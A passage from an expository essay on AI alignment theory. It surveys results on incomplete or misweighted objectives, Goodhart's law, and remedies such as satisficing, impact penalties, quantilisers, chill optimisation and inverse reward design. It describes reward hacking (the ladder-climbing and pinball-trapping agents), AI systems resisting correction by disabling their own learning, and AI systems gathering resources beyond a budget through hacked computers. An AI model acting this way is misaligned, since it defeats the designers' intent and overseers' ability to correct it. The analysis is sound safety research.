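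The bottom row follows from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem. If the AI settles on a final state, every attribute the objective doesn't mention is at its minimum in that state. To see why, suppose the AI has settled on a world with 8 of happiness, 6 of learning and nothing else. It could lower learning to 5.9, which would free 1.19 units of resources without changing the objective's value, because the objective doesn't mention learning. Using those resources for happiness would raise it to about 8.07. That would raise the objective's value, so the AI hadn't reached its highest score. The same step is available in any world where an unmentioned attribute is above its minimum.

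The argument works for any objective that always increases with each attribute it includes, as long as every attribute uses resources. Neth (2026) points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that it even applies to an objective that includes nothing people value. If people want happiness and the AI maximizes smiles, happiness is an omitted attribute. The AI will reduce happiness to its minimum if happiness and smiles compete for resources, however closely the two were correlated before.

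### When the loss has no limit

An attribute's minimum might be quite tolerable, so reaching it isn't necessarily a disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives conditions under which an incomplete objective can make the world arbitrarily bad.

For any level of true utility u, however low, we can collect all the states that the resource limit allows and that are worth at least u, ignoring for now how low each attribute can really go. The theorem requires this set to be *compact* for every u, which here means that the set includes its own edges and doesn't go on forever in any direction. If you push the world far enough in any direction, it either breaks the resource limit or becomes worse than u.

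If the condition holds, maximising any objective that leaves out at least one attribute will eventually push true utility down to u or below, provided an unmentioned attribute can fall low enough. The theorem also includes the converse, that if the condition fails, an AI could maximise some incomplete objective while true utility stays above u.

The sum of squares is no good for illustrating this, because −3 squared uses as many resources as 3 squared. Neth has an example that works below zero. There are two attributes, happiness x and beauty y, the true value is x + y, and the limit is

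2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

The best world has about 3.32 each of happiness and beauty, a total of 6.64. An AI that maximises only happiness will push beauty as low as it can go. If beauty can't go below 0, happiness and the total are both 4.25. If beauty can fall to −10, the total is about −5.7, and if it can fall to −100, the total is about −95.7. The AI will lower beauty from 0 to −100 even though this frees only one unit of resources, which raises happiness by about 0.07.

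Neth also gives a case where the condition fails. Suppose happiness (x) and beauty (y) are limited by x + y ≤ 5, the true value is x + 2y, and the AI maximises beauty alone. Each point of happiness it gives up adds one point of beauty, which is worth twice as much. The AI can keep making this trade forever and the world keeps getting better, so leaving out happiness is harmless here. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that harm comes from trades that are worthwhile at first and later stop being so, either because people care less about getting more of something they already have plenty of, or because each further gain in it requires giving up more of something else.

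### Two better conditions

Neth thinks compactness is the wrong explanation for why incomplete objectives fail, because it is too weak in one way and too strong in another.

The theorem is too weak because it doesn't guarantee any harm in the world as it is. Suppose the same four values start in a poor world at only 1 each, a total of 4. The resource limit hasn't changed and compactness still holds. An AI that maximises happiness alone still ends with 10 of happiness and nothing else, so the total rises from 4 to 10. The AI could have reached 12.8 by raising happiness to 9.85 and leaving the rest alone, but it gives up the last three points of learning, love and diversity for another 0.15 of happiness. That is a bad trade, but people are still better off than when they started. The theorem would guarantee a loss only if the other values could fall far below zero, and in this example they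 stop at zero.

The compactness condition is too strong because it rules out any true utility function with a floor. If no world can be worth less than some amount u, then the collection of worlds worth at least u includes every world, even those in which an attribute has fallen without limit, so it can't be compact. But an incomplete objective can still do harm when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth shows this by rescaling happiness plus beauty so that every world scores between 0 and 1 and the ranking of worlds stays the same. Compactness then fails, but an AI that starts with 3 of each and maximises happiness still lowers the score from 0.998 to 0.986.

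Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every best possible world, at least one unmentioned attribute is above its minimum. When it holds, the AI can never reach a best possible world, because maximising the proxy drives every unmentioned attribute to its minimum. The four-value example easily meets this condition, because the best world has 5 of each value. Neth compares the attributes to people bargaining over a fixed sum of money. The best settlement would presumably give something to at least one person who missed the meeting.

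Falling short of the best possible outcome is a mild failure, and the AI that started from the poor world also fell short. The *Actual Balance* condition is about whether the outcome is worse than the present. It holds if some attribute the proxy omits is above its minimum today, and every possible world with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. When it holds, maximising the proxy is certain to eventually leave people worse off than they are today.

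Only one of the two starting points meets the Actual Balance condition. Without any diversity, the highest total the other three values can reach is 17.3, with each at 5.77. A world that starts with a total of 18 is better than that, so the condition holds and the AI must eventually do harm. A world that starts with a total of 4 is worse, so the condition fails. The condition is stricter than it needs to be. A world with 4 of everything has a total of 16 and also fails the test, but maximising happiness alone would still lower its total to 10, because the AI removes learning and love as well as diversity.

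Neth finds Actual Balance plausible for the real world because things are usually the way they are for some reason. But its plausibility seems to depend on what the goal leaves out. Most people would agree that any world without consciousness is worse than the present one. It is much less clear that every world without diversity is worse, since a uniform world with no cancer or war might be better than ours.

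Neth also defines two measures of the loss. The ideal loss is the value of the best possible world minus the value of the world the AI produces, which is 20 − 10 = 10 in the running example. The actual loss is the value of the starting point minus the value of the world the AI produces. This is 8 from the first starting point and −6, a gain, from the second. The ideal loss is also the most value anyone should give up to find out the true objective and use it instead of the proxy.

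### Every value named, with the wrong weights

In all these examples the objective leaves something out. A longer list of values may not be enough, because, as Neth noted, an objective can also mention everything and get the weights wrong. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) studied that case in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*.

In the running example, suppose the AI maximises 10H + L + V + D. It values all four things and will never reduce one without increasing another. It ends with 9.85 of happiness and 0.99 of each of the others, an unweighted total of about 12.8. The table compares this with other objectives under the same resource limit.

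| What the AI maximises | Total of the four values |
|---|---|
| All four, equally weighted | 20 |
| All four, happiness counting double | 18.9 |
| Happiness, learning and love | 17.3 |
| Happiness and learning | 14.1 |
| All four, happiness counting ten times | 12.8 |
| Happiness only | 10 |

The loss is 2.7 points when the goal leaves out diversity, and 7.2 points when it includes diversity but gives happiness ten times the weight of any other value. A person checking the two goals would probably prefer the complete list, even though it leads to the larger loss in this world.

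In the table, an AI that leaves out one of the four values still achieves 87% of what was possible, because the true value is a sum. If it were a product, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's simplest model, leaving out diversity would reduce the value to zero. Counting happiness double would preserve 65% of the best possible value, and counting it ten times would preserve 1.5%. The same mistake can therefore be mild or ruinous depending on how values combine, which nobody has established.

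Cross and colleagues prove a general result about wrong weights (Theorem 6.1). They call an objective a trade-off proxy if it always rewards more of every attribute that people care about, even if it exchanges one attribute for another at the wrong rate. They call an objective η-catastrophic if stronger and stronger optimisation is certain to bring the expected true value down to η or lower. The frontier is the set of possible worlds in which no attribute can increase without another decreasing. If the attributes can't grow without limit, an η-catastrophic trade-off proxy exists exactly when some world on the frontier is worth η or less.

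The world with 10 of happiness and nothing else is on the frontier, because there is nothing left to take from. It is worth 10. So by the theorem there must be an objective that rewards all four values and still leads to a world with only one of them. Adding up weighted values won't quite do it, because the first scrap of learning is so cheap that any fixed weight makes it worth buying. But the AI could maximise

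H + (L² + V² + D²)/100.

This always goes up when learning, love or diversity does, yet it scores 10 for pure happiness and only 5.75 for the balanced world.

Cross and colleagues give the more familiar example of an AI that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget and whose objective rewards both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction. Some such objectives would lead it to serve as many meals as possible, all of them horrible.

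Naming every value gives some protection. A trade-off proxy always takes the world to the frontier, so it can't waste resources, and in the running example it can't do worse than 10. It could reach the worst possible world only if that world were also on the frontier, which would require an unusual set of possibilities.

Weights can also be wrong because an objective treats a means as an end. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) describe a small example in which this produces the worst possible outcome, and the example adapts easily to cancer research. Suppose laboratory work is worth nothing in itself and takes 98 days on average. A one-day trial follows, worth −1 because it is hard on the patients, and a cure worth 100 comes the next day. Then work starts on the next cancer. Each cycle takes 100 days on average and is worth 99, or about 1 a day.

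Now suppose the objective gives 5 points for each day of trials, since trials lead to cures. In a hundred days, an AI that goes on to the cure scores 105, while one that keeps the trial running scores 500. Five points is small next to the 100 for a cure, but the AI can collect it every day, so it never finishes the trial. The true value is then −1 a day, the lowest possible in this world.

Something similar happened in an experiment that Van Roy describes. People compared short clips of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. They preferred clips in which the player was getting closer. A system trained on their choices climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there.

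### Wrong in only a few places

Developers might avoid choosing weights by training an AI until its judgements agree with people's almost everywhere. Cross and colleagues also examine this approach, and their results look alarming at first.

They illustrate the simplest version with a railway junction. Two trains are approaching, and an AI controls a switch for each. If both trains go straight on, all is well. If one turns, it is delayed, and if both turn, they crash. Each setting has a value between 0 and 1:

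| Setting | Value to people | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight on | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The AI agrees with people exactly in three cases out of four, and it will still crash the trains. Theorem 4.1 generalises this. Suppose there are N possible states and people consider none of them perfect. The weakest guarantee that rules out every objective leading to the worst state is that the AI disagrees with people about less than 1/N of the states, which means about none of them. Twenty switches already have more than a million settings, and a single wrong value could be enough to lead to the worst one. The requirement is looser if people regard many states as perfect, because a harmful objective then has to be wrong about all of those as well.

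Theorem 5.1 concerns a continuous world, such as one described by the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. Developers might guarantee that the AI's values are within a small tolerance of people's in all but a small share of cases. According to the theorem, however small the tolerance and the share are, some objective will meet this guarantee and still lead to the worst possible world.

Roughly speaking, the proof constructs the AI's values by adding a thin spike to people's own values at the state they consider worst, so that the AI ranks that state best. The spike can be made thin enough for the test to miss it, and it doesn't have to be very thin. If the world has ten dimensions, a spike that reaches a tenth of the way across in every direction fills less than one ten-millionth of it. Testing the worst state directly would exclude a spike there, but not one right beside it.

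These theorems prove that harmful objectives exist among those that pass the test, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe the objective in their proof as not particularly natural. They expect the most natural objectives to serve people well if the test is strong enough. To estimate how likely a disaster is, one would need to know how likely training is to produce each objective, and their model doesn't include those probabilities.

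There is evidence that machine learning favours simple functions, which might make a spike at the worst state less likely. This effect is hard to quantify, because what counts as simple depends on the language used to describe things. Simple objectives can also be wrong. "Anything smile-shaped" is arguably a simpler concept than "a smile on a human face", and it has a spike at the molecular smileys.

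### From possible to likely

Work on the statistics of Goodhart's law is a step towards estimating the missing probabilities. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) treat a plan's score as its true value plus an error. They model optimisation as keeping only the plans that score above a threshold, and study how the average true value of those plans changes as the threshold rises.

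If true values and errors both follow bell curves, and true values vary more than errors do, optimising harder keeps helping. This is called the benign case. Suppose the errors are independent of the true values and have a third of their variance. A plan that scores 20 points above average will then, on average, really be 15 points above it. Among the very best-scoring plans, the score becomes almost useless for telling which is better, but choosing high-scoring plans is still a good policy.

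The result changes if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are much more common than on a bell curve. A plan with an extremely high score then usually has an extreme error. If the error is independent of the true value, and true values have no heavy tail, optimisation stops helping beyond some point. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case in which the largest errors tend to occur where the true value is lowest, so optimisation does harm. With one choice of settings, raising the threshold tenfold cuts the average true value about a hundredfold, towards its minimum.

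*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a similar range, including a catastrophic case in which the expected true value falls without limit. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that stronger optimisation doesn't always leave people with less of what they really want, because the effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment. A proxy therefore needs testing under the level of optimisation pressure it will face in use.

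The smile-counting AI seems to belong to the harmful case. Its measure is most wrong about worlds full of tiny smiles, which have no people in them. A goal learned from many human judgements might have less heavy-tailed errors. Nobody seems to know, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common heavy-tailed errors are in practice.

### What the models assume

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model holds resources fixed, but an AI capable of transforming the world would probably also make it richer. If the limit in the running example rose from 100 to 400, an AI that maximised happiness alone would raise it to 20, which is more than the total of 18 that people started with. Enough growth can make up for any omission if values are added together, but not if they are multiplied, because a single value at zero makes the whole product zero.

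The model also assumes that every attribute always uses up resources and never helps to produce another. In reality, some values help to produce others, so an AI that maximised happiness would keep some learning and love if they were the most efficient way to produce it. This offers little protection if the AI is powerful enough to find a more efficient way.

The argument also assumes that there is one true value function to compare the outcome with, but Neth shows that a weaker assumption is enough. Compactness depends on how one measures utility, but Actual Balance only requires that worlds can be ranked from worse to better, and the ranking can be incomplete. It still has to be somebody's ranking, and people rank worlds differently. In the running example, if one person weights the four values equally and another counts happiness double, each would get about 94% of what they wanted from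 a world designed for the other. The figure would be much lower for people who disagreed as much as Carlsmith's two kinds of utilitarian.

The theorems about missing values and wrong weights describe what happens when optimisation continues without limit. They don't establish how soon the harm begins, and Neth quotes Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead. In the running example, somebody who told the AI to maximise happiness and switched it off when happiness reached 5 would have had the best possible world, even though the objective left out three of the four values. But they would have needed some other way to know when to stop, because the AI's own score was still rising.

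## Limiting how far an incomplete goal is pursued

One way to decide when an AI should stop is to write the stopping point into its goal. Somebody could ask for a treatment for one type of tumour, by a certain date and within a certain budget, instead of a cure for cancer. This goal still leaves out most of what people care about, but an AI that can achieve it with one laboratory and ten years' funding has less to gain from taking everyone else's land and electricity.

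### Tasks with an end

Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* defines a task as a goal that an AI can achieve as fully as possible by working on a limited part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. By this definition, minimising the number of cancer cases isn't a task, but the tumour treatment looks like one.

Alignment Forum's *Task AGI* gives several reasons why an AI that carries out tasks might be easier to make safe. It can ask its users questions before and during the work, and its developers can keep it no more capable than the task requires. Describing a safe way to cure cancer is still difficult, but may be simpler than describing everything people value. By the page's estimate, this might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". One drawback is that an AI that takes orders remains a temptation to the people who give them.

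Limits written into a goal don't help much if the AI still looks for the highest-scoring plan. Yudkowsky's cauldron-filling AI kept working because it could never be completely sure that the cauldron was full. In Arbital's version with a 1 pm deadline, the AI pours water until then. An AI with the tumour goal might likewise use up its whole budget and then look for resources outside it, such as misled volunteers or hacked computers.

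*Satisficing* means accepting any plan that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. Let U be 1 if a working treatment exists by the deadline and 0 otherwise, so that the expected value of U is the probability of success. A satisficer accepts plan a if

E[U(a)] ≥ t,

where t might be 0.95. A plan with a 96% chance of success passes, and the AI gains nothing by raising the chance to 99.9%.

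The target has to be modest. In the earlier example, where four values share 100 units of resources, a target of 5 for happiness is compatible with the best possible world, but a target of 9 isn't. Decent plans also have to be able to reach the target. If honest research has a 60% chance of success and t is 0.95, only plans that go beyond honest research can pass.

Even with a sensible target, the rule doesn't determine which acceptable plan the AI will choose. Trials on kidnapped patients might have a 99% chance of success, and they would pass just as trials on volunteers would. An AI with a 95% target for the cauldron could still flood the whole workshop, as Arbital notes, or destroy the world after 1 pm.

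Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that a satisficer able to rewrite itself might become a maximiser, because a maximiser would meet the target too. A reader supplied an example. Sally, who wants an expected total of at least nine paperclips, enters a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, then ten if she refuses the nine. As a satisficer she would take the nine, giving an expected total of (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximiser she would hold out for ten, giving (8 + 10)/2 = 9. She can therefore meet her target only by becoming a maximiser.

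Another reader thought the trouble came from how Armstrong had defined a satisficer, and argued that if paperclips beyond the ninth were worth nothing to Sally, she would have no reason to change. Armstrong replied that an agent like this is already a maximiser, with a limit on its score. It would therefore have the same problem as the AI that can't stop checking its work.

### Penalties for side effects

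An AI could also lose points for changing things that nobody asked it to change. A low-impact AI, as Arbital's *Low impact* defines it, tries to avoid disastrous side effects by avoiding large side effects of any kind. If its task is to paint all cars pink, it shouldn't do so with self-replicating machines that go on replicating after they have painted the last car. In a simple version, the AI picks the action a with the highest value of

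U(a) − λ·d(a).

Here d(a) is the difference between the world after the action and some *baseline*, and λ is the price of each unit of difference.

Suppose ordinary research scores 60 on the tumour goal and changes the world by 10 units, while research that takes over a city's power supply scores 90 and changes the world by 100. With no penalty, the AI takes over the power supply. With λ = 1, ordinary research scores 50 and the takeover scores −10, so the AI chooses ordinary research. With λ = 7, even ordinary research scores −10, so the AI does nothing, which scores 0. Any λ between 1/3 and 6 works here, but nobody could calculate that range without already knowing the plans. A cautious developer might start with a very high λ and lower it until the AI did something useful.

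Choosing the baseline is harder. If it is today's world, the AI is penalised for changes that would have happened anyway, such as children growing up or another laboratory making a discovery, so it has a reason to prevent them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) to use the world as it would have been if the AI had never existed. Other people's discoveries then don't add to the penalty. But in that world the patients die, so every patient the AI saves counts as a difference, along with everything that patient goes on to do. The AI could reduce its penalty by curing the tumour and then letting the patient die of something else on about the expected date. Developers could exempt the benefits of the cure from the penalty, but they would first have to list those benefits.

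The penalty also needs a way to measure difference. Digging a pond moves far more matter than poisoning somebody, so the pond would score worse on a purely physical measure. A better measure has to give more weight to the things people care about, which requires knowing what those are. The values missing from the goal could easily be missing from the penalty too.

If developers could solve these problems, the penalty would work very well. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider an AI that holds constant every attribute its goal leaves out. If it also ranks the attributes in its goal as people would, every gain in its score is a real gain for people. In the example with four values, such an AI maximising happiness would stop at the best possible world if it started with 3 of happiness and 5 of each other value. If it started with 1 of each, it would end far from the best world, but it wouldn't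 remove the other three values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is difficult to make an AI preserve a large, unknown set of attributes.

### Picking from the better ordinary plans

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design called a *quantiliser*, which needs no list of side effects. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. A quantiliser starts with a set of ordinary plans, such as those a person might carry out, each weighted by how likely a person is to choose it. It ranks the plans by how well they meet its objective, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random according to their weights. In MIRI's example, an AI could reduce cancer rates by giving people some other fatal disease. Hardly anybody would choose that plan, so a quantiliser probably wouldn't either, however well the plan scored.

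Discarding the other plans makes each remaining plan at most 1/q times as likely as before. If D(a) is the probability of plan a among ordinary plans, and Q(a) is the probability that the quantiliser picks it, then

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Suppose one ordinary plan in a million is disastrous and q is one in a thousand. Out of a million equally likely plans, the quantiliser keeps the thousand that score best. At worst the disastrous plan is one of them, and the quantiliser has a one in a thousand chance of picking it. A maximiser would certainly pick it if it had the highest score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The choice is very likely safe even if nobody knows which apple is rotten.

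The random choice helps because the bad plans tend to be the ones an optimiser prefers. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied agents whose reward signal is wrong in some states. They found that when only a small share of states have wrong rewards, a quantilising agent loses little on average, while standard agents can lose nearly everything. If the states with wrong rewards were scattered at random, the random choice would make no difference.

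A smaller q gives better results but less protection. The table assumes that the scores of ordinary plans follow a bell curve, and measures them in standard deviations above the average. It also assumes that one plan in a million is disastrous, and that a disaster counts as a loss of 10,000 standard deviations.

| Fraction kept (q) | Average score | Chance of disaster, at most | Average after the cost of disaster, at least |
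|---|---|---|---|
| All plans | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | −0.01 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.75 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.65 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.67 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.67 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.37 | 1 in 1,000 | −6.63 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.95 | certain | −9,995 |

In this example, the guarantee is highest, at about 1.9, when q is roughly one in forty. Lowering q from one in a thousand to one in a million adds only 1.6 to the score and could make the disaster certain.

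Performance suffers much more if success is rare, because the inequality limits the chance of picking good plans as well as bad ones. If only one ordinary plan in a million would lead to a cure, a quantiliser with q at one in a thousand has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of picking one. Quantilising is therefore suited to doing a job somewhat better than people already do it. It might find a better treatment for one type of tumour, but it is unlikely to end cancer.

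The protection depends on the set of ordinary plans. If one plan in a thousand is disastrous and q is also one in a thousand, the bound on the probability of disaster is 1, which is no protection. A set of plans taken from the history of medicine would include experiments on people who never consented, and might include building a powerful AI and telling it to cure cancer. MIRI expects a quantiliser not to hand its work over to a maximiser, provided that doing so would be bizarre by the standards of its set of plans. That was a reasonable assumption about human plans in 2015, but it is much less reasonable now.

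A quantiliser's risks also add up over many decisions. If an AI worked on a hundred types of tumour, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster each time, it would have nearly a 10% chance of causing at least one disaster. If it imitated people instead, the total risk would be only about one in ten thousand.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined another assumption, that the objective may overrate plans but can't underrate them by much. Ordinary plans often do some good that the objective leaves out. A doctor's plan might include time spent comforting patients, which the top-scoring thousandth of plans might have cut. If these hidden benefits can be arbitrarily large, a quantiliser loses its guarantee and only copying people keeps one. Carey's essay *When to use quantilization* (2019) explains that copying is relatively safe because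 people who write a goal may forget to mention some possible failures, but they shouldn't leave out mistakes that they often make themselves.

Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with flawed objectives, using recordings of people as the ordinary plans. In one, a car had to get out of a valley and reach a finish line, but its objective rewarded being far to the right. A system trained to maximise the objective parked on the right-hand hill. In another, the goal was to move forward, but the objective rewarded leaning forward, and the maximiser fell over. In the third, a pinball game, the maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers and collected points indefinitely.

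Quantilisers did better than the maximisers on all three tasks, judged by what the designer really wanted. On the leaning task, a quantiliser with q at one in a hundred also clearly beat a system that simply copied people, but on the other two tasks quantilisers did somewhat worse than the copier. The theory provided a guarantee only for pinball.

LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantiliser as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. The obvious way to build one is to generate many ordinary plans, score them and pick at random from the best, but with q at one in a thousand this takes thousands of plans for every decision. Cross and colleagues still recommend research on designs like this. They think people who discovered a mistake in such a system's values could correct it more easily than in a maximiser, which might try to get around the correction.

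### Stopping when things get worse

People could also write the best proxy they can for what they value, even if it is incomplete, and let an AI maximise it. If the world starts getting worse, they stop the AI and try to write a better proxy. Neth calls this "chill optimization". It only requires people to measure whether the world is improving, not how good it is.

In the example with four values, the total peaks at 20 when happiness reaches 5. Somebody who checks after each further point would see a slight fall at 6 and stop the AI with the total at 19.9. If the effects took longer to appear and the fall became visible only when happiness reached 9, the total would already be down to 16.5. Stopping the AI would prevent further losses but wouldn't restore what people had already lost.

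Neth considers this a plausible remedy for public policy and for AI, but mentions several ways it can fail. The world might get worse from the start. A natural disaster might make the world worse while the AI is helping, and people would then stop the AI for the wrong reason. The remedy also depends on the AI letting people switch it off.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse a version in which a person checks the world at regular intervals and each time either gives the AI an objective or switches it off. Without further assumptions, the only safe choice is to switch the AI off immediately, because it could destroy any amount of a value its objective leaves out, for a tiny gain, before the first check. They therefore assume that the AI is *efficient*, meaning that it takes resources from omitted values only to use those resources for its objective.

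### Revising the goal along the way

With regular checks, a series of incomplete goals can lead to the best possible world. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as roughly how much true value people would gain from spending one more unit of resources on it. In the example with four values, the most sensitive attribute is whichever one people have least of. At each check, the person gives the AI an objective that mentions only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the AI keeps the others constant.

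Suppose the world starts with plenty of happiness and little diversity. If the AI finishes each trade before the person revises the goal, three revisions are enough:

| Attributes in the goal | Happiness | Learning | Love | Diversity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 18 |
| Happiness and diversity | 5.83 | 4 | 4 | 5.83 | 19.66 |
| Happiness and learning | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5.83 | 19.83 |
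| Love and diversity | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Every goal in the table leaves out half of what people care about, but together they produce the best possible world. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this method always converges to a best possible state (Proposition 5). The proof requires the compactness condition from the previous section and returns that never increase as an attribute grows.

Neth objects that people needed a proxy because they lacked the measurements this method requires. Any attribute might have to appear in the goal at some point, so people must be able to measure all of them. Calculating sensitivities also requires knowing how true value changes, and the AI can't hold diversity constant if nobody can measure it.

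The objection rules out using the method as an exact procedure, but perhaps not as a rough guide. Choosing the two attributes only requires judging which is scarce and which is plentiful, and people can often tell that they have too few friends and more than enough entertainment without measuring either. Keeping everything else constant is harder, because an AI could slowly erode something that nobody was watching. Neth agrees that changing the proxy can sometimes prevent harm. Another option is to use several proxies and require good results on all of them, but they may all miss the same value.

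### Cancer and happiness under these limits

Most of these remedies suit the tumour goal fairly well. The AI can finish, because a treatment either passes its trials or doesn't. Doctors' research proposals provide a large set of ordinary plans, and inspectors can visit a single laboratory to look for side effects. The main drawback is that one treatment doesn't end cancer, so people would have to set many more tasks, each with its own risk.

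Making people happy has no natural stopping point. An AI can finish organising a party for thirty neighbours on Saturday for £300, but anyone who wants people to be happy wants them to stay happy after the party. A target such as an average life satisfaction of 7 out of 10 would let the AI stop. But it is hard to justify settling for 7 if 8 is possible, and the AI could still reach 7 by manipulating the survey.

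A penalty for side effects also works less well for happiness than for curing cancer. Developers can at least try to separate a shrinking tumour from everything else that changes. But happier people may leave their jobs, get married or move abroad, and it isn't clear which of these changes are side effects and which are part of the goal.

A quantiliser would probably avoid the worst plans for happiness, such as brain surgery, because people rarely use them to make each other happier. It might not have prevented the email to Rob Pike, because sending thank-you messages to strangers is fairly ordinary. Stopping early worked in that case, but it would work much less well against an AI that gradually changed what people wanted, because the people responsible for noticing that life was getting worse might be quite content by then.

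## Having the AI work out what was meant

The limits in the previous section restrain an AI but leave it with the same incomplete goal. *Indirect specification* changes the goal by giving the AI a way to find out what people want instead of a description of it. Soares compares this to recognising cats in videos. Nobody can write a rule that reliably picks out cats, but people can build a system that learns to do it from examples.

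The main proposals differ in what the AI learns from. It could use outcomes people have labelled, the goal they wrote, their behaviour, or a prediction of what they would want if they knew more.

### Learning from labelled outcomes

In Soares's basic design, the AI predicts the outcome of each available action, rates the outcomes, and takes the action whose outcome it rates highest. People label some outcomes as good or bad, and each label changes the ratings. Hibbard's machines would have learned from faces in much the same way, and the labels leave the same gaps. But Soares describes several problems that better labels wouldn't solve.

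One problem is that the AI may prefer the ratings it already has. If it currently gives a high rating to a world full of robots that imitate happy people, it can predict that more labels would lower this rating and lead it to build fewer robots. That outcome is worse by its current ratings, so its best action may be to disable the part of itself that learns. Soares wants a *corrigible* system, which would have no incentive to resist correction, but knew of no complete design for one in 2015.

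The labels can also lose their meaning. An AI that learns to make diamond might identify it by the carbon atoms in its model of the world. If it later adopts a better physics in which the basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons, it may no longer find any carbon atoms, leaving it nothing to aim for. The label "happy person" could likewise stop matching anything in the AI's model.

Ideally, the AI would notice what the labels leave open and ask, but there may be too many questions to ask them all. Soares imagines a system that asks about wind patterns in its first week and elevation in its second, and doesn't ask whether happy people need brains until long after the programmers have lost interest. An AI with a good model of people would know which question mattered. Soares calls a system that uses such a model to act on people's intentions a "do what I mean" architecture.

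### Treating the written goal as evidence

A written goal is also evidence of what its author wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She has only lawns and dirt paths in mind, so her objective has no penalty for lava. A robot that takes the objective literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest way. But there was no lava where Alice tested the robot, so an objective with a huge penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour there. The robot therefore can't conclude from her objective that she doesn't mind lava.

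The method assumes that people tend to write goals that would work well in the situations they have in mind. In symbols,

P(written goal | true wish) ∝ exp(β·V),

where V is how good the results would be in those situations, judged by the true wish, and β measures how skilled the author is at writing goals. The AI then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the goal to the wish.

The same steps apply to "cure cancer", here with invented numbers and β = 1. The person setting the goal has two plans in mind, a small research programme and a large one, both using volunteers. They could write "cure cancer", which would lead the AI to choose the large programme, or "save money", which would lead it to choose the small one. The AI considers three wishes the person might have and initially treats them as equally likely.

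| | Cures only | Cures, but only with consent | Saving money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the small programme | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Value of the large programme | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Chance that the author writes "cure cancer" | 95% | 95% | 12% |
| Probability of the wish, given those words | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| Value of giving everyone tumours | 10 | −990 | 0 |

The words "cure cancer" nearly rule out the wish to save money, but they don't help the AI choose between the first two wishes. Both programmes use volunteers, so the question of consent never came up.

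Now the AI discovers Russell's plan of giving everyone tumours to test drugs on. A literal AI adopts the plan because it scores 10 rather than 4. An AI that averages over the three wishes scores the plan at about −461 and the large programme at about 3.9, so it stays with the volunteers.

This result depends on which wishes are on the list. Suppose the AI also considered a fourth wish, in which experiments without consent were worth +1,000. The words "cure cancer" would fit that wish just as well, so the good and bad possibilities would cancel, and the tumour plan would win by 9.6 to 3.9. People would dismiss the fourth wish at once, but an AI that knew nothing else about people would have no reason to. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have their robot choose the plan with the best worst case. The large programme's worst case is 2 and the tumour plan's is −990, so the AI again chooses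 the volunteers.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that such caution makes their robot avoid unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as lava. A cancer AI might likewise reject a safe treatment because it worked in a way the goal's author had never imagined. The researchers expect that the AI will need to ask follow-up questions. Here, one question about consent would be enough to tell the first two wishes apart.

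In the simpler simulations, the robot could detect lava directly and reliably avoided it. In harder ones, it received 50 numbers for each patch of ground, with no direct signal for lava. It still avoided lava when it worked from the raw numbers, but every method did worse when the system first had to classify each patch as dirt, grass or target, because it could mistake lava for a target. The method also can't be expected to work unless the possibilities it considers include something close to the true wish. If the AI has no way to represent consent, it can't infer that the person who made the wish cares about consent.

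### Learning while helping

An AI could also learn by working alongside the person. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a game, now usually called an *assistance game*, in which a human and a robot receive the same reward but only the human knows what it depends on. The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) contrasts assistance games with training on human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly and so gives it an incentive to deceive them. Deceiving the human doesn't raise the model's score in an assistance game, because the score depends on what the human really wants.

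One test of the idea used a version of the building game Minecraft. A person had a particular house in mind, which the assistant couldn't see. Each correct change earned a point, and each wrong one lost a point. There were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier studies had used fewer than twenty possible goals.

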